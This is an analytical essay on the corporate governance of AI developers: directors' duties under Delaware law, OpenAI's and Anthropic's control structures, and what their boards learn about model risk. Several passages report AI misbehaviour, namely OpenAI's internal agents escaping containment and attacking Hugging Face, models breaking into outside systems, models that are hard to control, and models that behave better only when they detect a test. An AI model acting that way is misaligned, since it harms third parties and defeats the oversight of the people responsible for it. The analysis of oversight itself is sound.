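Section 362 of Delaware's corporate statute requires a benefit corporation to name a public benefit in its charter. Section 365 requires the directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

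The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest, and *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) points out that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. A board that gave safety 10 percent of its attention and one that gave it 90 percent could therefore both say they had complied.

Directors of ordinary companies have a narrower duty. In 2024 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta does to the wider economy. Travis Laster, the judge in the McDonald's case, dismissed the suit. He held that directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties to its shareholders only as investors in that company. Meta's board can still study harm to outsiders, but its legal reason for doing so is that the harm may eventually cost Meta money.

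Suppose the imaginary developer Tern sells an old model cheaply, and fraudsters use it to empty thousands of pensioners' bank accounts. Nobody can trace the fraud to Tern's model, so Tern loses nothing. An ordinary company's directors could reasonably leave the matter to managers. If Tern were a benefit corporation, its directors would have to weigh the pensioners' interests, so they would need to know about the harm. Section 365 gives them another reason to learn about it, because it protects a balancing decision only if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

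The same section removes most of the penalty for failing to balance these interests. Directors owe no duty to the pensioners themselves. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of the clause that protects careless directors from damages. If Tern had that clause, its directors would owe no damages for ignoring the fraud, although a court could still order them to balance the interests properly.

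A shareholder might bring a Caremark claim over the same failure, arguing that a board that never asked about outsiders made no decision for section 365 to protect. The directors would answer that this is still a balancing claim. No Delaware court seems to have settled the point, but the directors' argument looks stronger because a Caremark suit recovers the company's losses, and Tern had none.

Benefit corporation status is more useful to a shareholder when the danger also threatens the company. A board whose charter commits it to developing AI responsibly can hardly deny that model risk is mission critical. Blue Bell's shareholders had to show that food safety was mission critical by relying on the fact that the company sold only ice cream.

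Section 366 adds a modest duty to gather information. At least every two years, a benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The board has to set objectives, choose standards for measuring progress and report facts against them. If an AI developer's board chose the number of serious alignment failures as a standard, managers would have to count them, but the board could instead choose a measure unrelated to model risk, such as the number of grants given to schools. The statute doesn't require an outside check. Greg Curtis, who runs the non-profit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form gives boards a lot of leeway in how they report on themselves, and that some companies could use it to look good while carrying on as usual.

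### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI's directors work under stricter rules than the statute imposes, because a charity controls the company. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. When it wanted to turn its business into a benefit corporation in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, raised the possibility of blocking it. They consented that October in return for a set of undertakings from OpenAI, including a memorandum of understanding with California.

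The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then owned 26 percent of the company but kept the power to appoint and remove all its directors. On most subjects, those directors balance interests as the directors of any benefit corporation do. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, describes this as a requirement to ignore investors entirely on those matters.

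The rule takes away a defence that other boards have. If directors of an ordinary company release a risky model early to protect revenue, they can probably defend that as a business judgment. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to give revenue as their reason. But they could still argue from the mission, by saying that it needs money or that falling behind would leave the field to less careful companies. The rule may therefore change the reasons recorded in the minutes more than the board's decisions.

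The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee does not intervene, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough.

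The committee can stop a release, so it needs to hear about dangers beforehand. The California memorandum therefore gives its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the right to observe the company's board meetings and see the safety information the directors receive. Few other legal documents entitle anyone at board level to information about model risk. Kolter still depends partly on managers, because if they leave a failed test out of the board's papers, he will miss it too.

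Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Delaware's conditions required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one more director who was not on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI models on human feedback. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Most of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a charity law expert, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have, but that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

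OpenAI made these promises to the two attorneys general, who are the main parties able to enforce them and could also agree to relax them. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried says that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask for changes.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

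No charity controls Anthropic. It divides power through five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, with at most 49.9 percent of the votes | Yes |
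| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

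Public investors cannot elect a single director against the founders' wishes. But if most of the founders can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share of the vote disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of them in any year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

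The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In late October 2026 it had four: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support that view.

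On paper the trust can control the board by replacing four directors who ignored a danger with four who would take it seriously, but in practice its majority is less secure because one of its four seats belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust chooses that director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder. If the committee and the employees sided with the founders, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees can together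 overrule the trust.

The trust had also left one of its seats empty after Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026. The seat was still vacant in late October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the board, with three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, could have tied, and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. The trust was designed to control the board, but for several months it did not have the votes to outvote the chief executive.

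Neither the trust nor the founders' share has a direct vote on whether to release a model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires leaving such decisions to the board either. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes the notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors. Under its safety policy, Anthropic also sends the trustees the same risk reports as the board. The trustees may therefore know as much about model risk as the directors, but apart from persuasion, their main remedy is to change the directors, which is slow if a launch is days away.

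### Guardians who do too much, and guardians who do too little

Fried and Reiter call people in these positions "self-appointed mission guardians". Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing by defending the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept this, but warn that guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

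Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that independent directors could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted. Gioino estimates that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion, though some of that fall was probably due to the company's unpopular attempt to buy a consumer health business in early 2022.

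The other example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Several leading researchers later quit to start competitors. Fried and Reiter suggest that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

Two cases are limited evidence, and one concerns an ice cream company. The OpenAI case is also hard to interpret, because an outside review found that the board dismissed Sam Altman over a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. But the board had complained that Altman was not "consistently candid" with it, so the dispute was partly about what directors were told. The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive for withholding information from them, and most of them lost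 their seats after using it. Later directors may have concluded that it is safer not to press for information.

The scholars think Anthropic has a better design, because a large enough majority of shareholders can abolish the trust and remove its directors. They call this a "kill switch" and expect it to make trustees back down before a conflict escalates. An older post from AI Lab Watch, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, treats much the same feature as a flaw, since a trust that shareholders can abolish may never do anything they dislike. Both are probably right about how trustees would behave, but they disagree about whether investors or trustees are more likely to be wrong.

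Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic published the founders' 50.1 percent vote. loops found nothing in the September charter that lets shareholders override the trust, and inferred that this power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. If that power survived the share sale and the founders' votes count toward it, outside investors cannot use it without the founders. The trustees would then need to keep the founders happy above all.

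Guardians seem more likely to do too little about model risk than to overreact. They can't overreact to a danger they haven't heard about, and they hear about most dangers from the executives whose plans they would interrupt.

### Getting the board's papers

A shareholder who wants to sue over poor oversight has to find out what the board knew. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Judges used to order companies to hand over emails when the formal papers were not enough, and such evidence helped the first Boeing suit survive.

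In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. A shareholder can now normally get only a fixed list of formal records, including the charter, minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors in connection with the board's actions, annual accounts, and questionnaires about directors' independence. To get anything else from a company that keeps these records, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific document is essential. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

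The change has a limited effect on reporting-system claims, because the minutes will still show if a developer's board never discussed model risk. It weakens red-flag claims more, because a warning that reached a director by email or in conversation may never come to light. A shareholder also can't obtain a researcher's memo that went no further than the chief executive, unless the shareholder already knows enough about it to ask for it by name.

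The wording may matter at Anthropic in particular. The list covers papers given to directors "in connection with" board action, but under the company's safety policy, directors usually receive a risk report after executives have made the decision. Anthropic could argue that a report sent only for information is not on the list. A shareholder would reply that reviewing the report is itself an action. Anthropic publishes versions of these reports, so the dispute would mostly be about redacted passages and staff comments.

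### Showing that the board cannot judge the claim

A shareholder in a Delaware company who argues that asking the board to sue would be futile must meet the test from the Facebook case, which the judge applies to each director in turn. A director cannot judge the claim fairly if he or she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such a likelihood. The shareholder can skip the request only if this is true of at least half the board.

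On a full Anthropic board of seven, that means four directors. A shareholder might get three by showing that Dario and Daniela Amodei were to blame and that one colleague was too close to them. The fourth would have to be someone the trust had chosen, and because the trustees have no money in Anthropic, it is harder to portray the directors they choose as the founders' friends. Independence from the founders should make these directors better supervisors, but it also protects the whole board from suits.

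At OpenAI, the shareholder could cite Fried's remark that Altman selected the current board as evidence that the directors aren't independent of him. Delaware judges have generally required more than this, because almost every director was chosen by somebody. The Foundation doesn't need to win that argument, because it can replace the company's directors with people willing to sue the old ones. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would first have to act against themselves.

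Texas has no futility exception, so a shareholder must make a written demand and usually wait 90 days before suing. The company can then ask the court to dismiss the suit if independent directors have investigated and decided against it.

### How many shares a plaintiff needs

A shareholder needs only one share to bring a Caremark suit in Delaware, but must have owned it when the wrong occurred. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 could not bring a derivative suit over what the board did that August.

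Section 367 sets a higher ownership threshold for suits to enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, which a pension fund could easily own but most individuals could not. OpenAI is unlisted, so its shareholders need the full 2 percent, which was worth $10 billion at the company's $500 billion valuation when it restructured. Latsonas reports that Microsoft held about 27 percent, and very few others could have met the requirement alone. The shareholders able to sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting humanity's interests are therefore its biggest investors, who also have the most to lose from a delayed launch.

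In May 2025, Texas changed its law to let a listed company bar derivative suits by anyone who holds less than a set stake of up to 3 percent. For a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent would be $30 billion of shares. Texas also wrote a strong business judgment rule into the statute for listed companies, which requires a shareholder to allege specific facts showing fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A board that had set up no way to hear about model risk might escape liability in Texas even if it would lose in Delaware, because the shareholder would have to show that the neglect was intentional. If SpaceX sets the threshold at 3 percent, a shareholder who suspects that its board knows nothing about the dangers of xAI's models will almost certainly be unable to bring a derivative suit over it.

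### Asking instead of suing

Shareholders can also try to get information by putting a proposal to a vote. An SEC rule requires listed companies to include qualifying proposals, at their own expense, in the voting materials they send out. An investor can qualify with $2,000 of shares held for three years, or $25,000 held for one. Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have used the rule to ask for reports on the risks of AI.

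These votes are usually advisory, and proposals at Alphabet and Meta have little chance of passing without the founders' support. But a proposal still obliges the board to explain publicly why it doesn't want to produce the report. On 17 September 2026, the SEC proposed scrapping the rule (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). If the rule is scrapped, access to the ballot will depend on state law and each company's own rules, unless the shareholder pays to canvass the other investors. Texas already lets listed companies require anyone making a proposal to own a stake of $1 million or 3 percent.

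Anthropic's new public investors have not held their shares long enough to use the SEC rule, and the rule may no longer exist by the time they have. They would also lose any vote that the founders opposed. Anthropic warns in its filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

### Attorneys general and victims

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are in a better position to enforce the duty than most shareholders, because they can demand documents and sue without owning shares or first asking OpenAI's board. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's Attorney General, said of the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

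The attorneys general have special power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. Latsonas writes that attorneys general oversee public benefit corporations as well as non-profits, but Delaware's benefit corporation law gives only shareholders an express right to enforce the balancing duty. Delaware's Attorney General could ask a court to revoke the charter of Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta for abusing its powers, but that remedy is so drastic that a board is unlikely to fear it over a missing safety report. State officials can also use unfair competition and nuisance laws against any developer, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Those suits target the company's conduct, not its directors' failure to inform themselves.

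Injured members of the public cannot enforce any of these duties. A patient harmed when Tern's model shut down a hospital could sue Tern for negligence, but could not sue its directors for failing to oversee the model, because they owed that duty to the company and its shareholders. Making Tern a benefit corporation would not change this, since section 365 expressly provides that directors owe no duty to the people affected. The patient could not gain the right to sue the directors by buying a share after the accident, and any damages from a shareholder's suit would go to Tern.

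There is a partial exception if the company goes bankrupt. In 2007 the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent company can bring derivative claims against its directors. If the accident ruined Tern, patients who had won judgments against it would be among its creditors, although a bankruptcy trustee would normally take over the claims against the directors. Any money recovered would go into the pool for creditors, so the patients might be paid something for the board's failure to find out.

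## What are the boards of AI developers in fact told?

Trustees who can replace directors, and a committee that can stop a release, can use those powers only if someone tells them about the danger. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies' own policies, which show what executives have promised to tell directors. There is much less evidence of what directors actually heard, and most of it concerns OpenAI, where a trial and the attack on Hugging Face made some of it public.

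### Twelve safety frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), is the broadest comparison of the promises. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if it could hardly be better. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked them.

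The median score was 18 percent overall and 20 percent for governance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent. A company that matched the best promise any of the twelve had made on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so the low scores aren't due to a lack of workable ideas.

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored more than 10 percent for board oversight of risk.

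| Developer | Governance overall | Board oversight | What the 2025 framework provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | The board approved changes to the policy and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | A board committee could demand information, and the board could reverse decisions |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | The board or its risk committee made the final decisions |
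| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | No structured reporting of risks to senior managers or the board |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | A leadership team, with few details |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" reviewed changes to the framework |

Even a count of three is generous. Anthropic scored only 25 percent because it had no board committee for risk, although its directors could expect more documents than Naver's. Naver scored 90 percent for giving its board the final decision, but only 10 percent for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. Directors who make the final decision but are promised no information can do little more than approve what managers present to them.

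The researchers scored documents rather than conduct, so a company that broke its promises could do well, while one with a vague framework would do badly even if its private habits were good. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall, but that does not affect the finding about boards.

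Alphabet and Meta are large listed companies with experienced boards, and their directors may well be told more than the frameworks require, but a private arrangement can lapse without anyone outside noticing. xAI's framework scored 75 percent for protecting staff who report violations, including to government agencies, so its engineers had a clearer written route for reporting to the government than its executives had for reporting to the board.

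These scores describe frameworks from 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed theirs. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also required every large developer to show directors the complaints that staff make through the internal channel, whatever is in its framework.

### What Anthropic promises its directors

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. Under the old version, the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the decision on a new model, and the reports behind it, before the release. Version 3.4 ties most of what the board and the trust receive to periodic risk reports, which executives normally approve first and which do not accompany each release. A director may therefore have a fuller view of the company's overall risk than in 2025, but less warning of any particular release.

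If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, its policy requires it to publish an analysis of that model's risks. The policy does not expressly require Anthropic to send the analysis to the board, so directors might have to rely on the published version.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has better rights to information than the company's board. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly on model training, test results and safeguards, but makes no similar promise to directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. The company needs the trust's approval for the reviewers but only has to consult the board about them.

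Otherwise, the policy requires an outside review only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic has since declared that threshold met, so compulsory reviews should become more common, although it could argue that none of its current models counts for this purpose. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before directors read the report, which would help the board more than any other change in the policy.

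Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can choose who receives their complaint, and the choices must include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one director must receive it. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. The board's quarterly update covers both the complaints the company confirmed and those it rejected, so directors have a chance to notice if managers dismiss complaints too easily.

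Anthropic also shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. If executives sent the board a misleading report, some of the employees who knew it was misleading would probably have read it too. An outside firm reviews roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, which presumably include sending the reports to directors. The review does not cover whether the decisions were sound.

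### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, gives the main advisory role to senior staff in the Safety Advisory Group. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to Stelling and colleagues, the advisory group receives a written report on each model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. That right is much less useful if nobody has told the committee that something is wrong, because it may not know what to ask for.

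In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. This is the framework that California can enforce. It requires OpenAI to present important changes in the framework to the committee, but its safety incident procedure requires staff to notify "appropriate internal teams" and does not mention directors. An executive who kept a serious incident from the committee therefore might not break any promise that California can enforce. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more on governance, but it is unclear whether that makes the older promises enforceable.

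For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversee the risk. This appears to be how OpenAI meets the Code's call for board-level oversight. The Irish directors are legally responsible for a product that other people design and test, mostly in San Francisco, and the framework does not specify which test results they receive.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were reaching the most serious thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by AI policy groups that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out in September that the 2025 text still did not reflect the split between the Foundation and the company, or the committee's power to halt a release.

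### What former OpenAI directors say they were not told

In spring 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, went to trial in Oakland. He argued that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. Several former board members testified about what Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told them before they dismissed him in November 2023.

Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, testified that its board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had seen screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

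Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she also described him misleading a fellow director about whether she wanted Toner off the board. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that jurors watched recorded testimony in which a director who had voted to dismiss Altman spoke of a "toxic culture of lying".

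Toner made a more specific complaint about safety in a 2024 podcast. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. If she is right, this matters more than the failure to tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT, because false information may stop directors from asking questions they might have asked if they had been told nothing.

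Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, wrote in The Economist that year that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. They also cited the outside review of his dismissal.

The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, as the law professor Stavros Gadinis recounts in Fortune, so it never decided whether Altman had misled the board. The former directors testified under oath, but they also had their own decision to defend. Executives may honestly have thought the ChatGPT launch was too small to mention, since it added a chat window to a type of model that OpenAI already sold. It turned out to be the most important launch in the company's history, which shows the danger of letting managers decide what is worth telling directors.

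Toner also testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. Even with complete honesty from the chief executive, the board would therefore have received a lot of uncertain results.

### The safety committee and the escaped agents

By 2026, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was receiving enough information to affect releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that it had twice formally asked the company to delay models, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays many other times. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, notes that the public does not know which models these were or why the committee wanted them delayed. Still, this is the best public evidence that people at board level in a frontier developer receive information about models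 that changes what the company does.

All of this concerned models on their way to release. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A committee that gets its information mostly through release reviews could do its job well and never hear about such a model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar weakness, because it covers internally used models only in some cases.

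Before the attack, few people inside OpenAI seem to have heard the news. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), even the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board that another team had seen an agent using in late May. The committee probably did not know either, unless somebody had told it but not those leaders. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain agents.

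Two employees had emailed a warning to top executives months earlier. That is a separate matter, because those executives could have passed it on to the board. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, argued in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the board should be liable if it now left the same managers in place. Delaware's courts would ordinarily treat a decision to keep them as a business judgment.

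The first public sign that the committee knew about the agents came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new security controls and their impact, and that the committee would oversee the company's review. It did not say when the briefings began. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack only the day before the announcement, so the committee may have heard almost as soon as the executives did. The announcement did not mention the company's own board, although most of the Foundation's directors also sit on it.

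The briefings covered the controls and how much they would slow research. That is a narrower subject than what the agents had done and why nobody had stopped them. A week later, OpenAI added that it would go through its completed review with the committee.

The committee may also struggle to use the information it receives. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. When asked about research staff at the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". The Foundation does not need researchers to supervise the company, but a committee without staff has to rely on the company's employees to explain their own mistakes. The campaign asked OpenAI to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, how it had kept the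 committee informed of each incident.

Directors at Anthropic and Meta, like those at OpenAI, had incidents to learn about in 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that models from both companies also broke into other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left them with internet access. Anthropic's directors were answerable for a prospectus that described such break-ins, so somebody had to tell them by November. Meta had no share offering that would have required its directors to consider the subject.

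### A report that understated the risk

In November 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the report understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. In a separate assessment that month, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

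It was the second time in a year that METR had criticized Anthropic's reporting on this subject, after objecting to the phrase "very low risk" in the February report. The understatement may not have been deliberate. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold in April and again in July, and it acknowledges in its policy that the idea has been hard to make measurable.

Under the policy, the directors should have received the August report together with comments from staff. They may also have seen evidence that the company kept from the public, so some of them may have had a more accurate picture than the report's public readers. But directors who relied on the report's conclusions would have underestimated how close the company was to the research threshold, which it declared met in November, even though they had followed a proper procedure and received a detailed document on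 time.

### What staff say, and who hears it

Later in November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

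Neither reply dealt with what the directors knew. Worry among many employees is not the same as a test result, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But if the account is even roughly right, a director of either company would want to know how many of the people closest to the models felt this way, and no risk report is designed to measure that.

Some of these worries could reach directors through SB 53's internal channel, but only if employees trust the company enough to report them.

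That trust has suffered at OpenAI. In early October 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter, the three wrote that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" of the company (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during its investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

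The company may have had good reasons that it cannot publish, but its remaining employees don't know them either, and some may now hesitate to put a warning in writing. The directors would then receive fewer complaints each quarter, which would look to them much like an improvement in safety.

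## Would more board reporting make AI developers safer?

Even if every serious warning about a model reached the directors promptly and in plain words, the developer would become safer only if the directors then decided differently from the executives who run it now. Some parts of the law push directors to do so, but others give a company reasons not to look for bad news. A board that knows about a danger may still conclude that the company gains by accepting it.

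### How a report can change a decision

A director who has read a warning can no longer say that nobody told her. If the board does nothing and the danger comes about, shareholders have part of the basis for a red-flag claim. A board that asks questions and orders fixes creates evidence in its own favour. Reporting also puts some pressure on executives, because they know that somebody will ask what they did about a warning that goes to the board.

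A route to the board also gives staff more influence over their managers. If a manager at a large developer expects that any complaint would appear in the next quarterly report under SB 53, ignoring a worried researcher becomes riskier, even if the researcher never complains.

Shareholders may read board minutes years later, so directors have a reason to discuss a danger properly at the time. Delaware weakened this incentive in March 2025, when it narrowed shareholders' access to company records. *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) found that the legislation that did this had no discernible effect on the value of Delaware companies, so investors may never have expected much from the incentive. But the legislation changed several other rules at once, and share prices would not reflect harm to anyone except shareholders.

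### Why a company may prefer not to know

Lawyers can use the same records against the company. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, worked out when this would discourage a company from monitoring itself. They considered a company that must pay for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it has been. Monitoring saves the company money by deterring some employees, but it also exposes wrongdoing that the authorities would otherwise have missed, which the company must then pay for.

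In their example, five employees break the rules if nobody monitors them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines as well as the cost of monitoring. Monitoring therefore cuts wrongdoing by 40 percent but raises the company's expected fines by half. A larger fine would not help, because it would raise expected fines in the same proportion with or without monitoring.

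The law can solve this by making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored. Suppose the fine is twice the cost of proper monitoring, and a company that monitors properly pays no fine. Without monitoring, a company still expects to pay one fine, so it chooses to monitor, which costs half as much.

Under this rule, a company that escapes all liability by monitoring has too little reason to prevent harm in other ways, or to do less of a dangerous business. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer high penalties with a large discount for companies that monitor and report, though even those companies would still pay for the harm they cause. Discounts alone seem to achieve little. Coffee (2022) argues that American companies rarely report their own misconduct despite legal incentives, and that courts impose penalties which companies can absorb as a cost of doing business.

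The theory needs some adjustment for AI because a model that detects a test may behave better only during the test, whereas a stockbroker who knows that his firm records his calls may behave better all the time. Testing a model therefore makes the public safer mainly when the developer fixes the problems that testing finds. Courts would also struggle to judge whether a developer had tested properly, since the methods are new and keep changing. Arlen and Kraakman expect even a badly specified duty to monitor to produce some monitoring, which is more than liability for harm might produce.

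Delaware already has a duty of this kind, because the reporting-system claim punishes ignorance. A board cannot make itself safe by hearing nothing.

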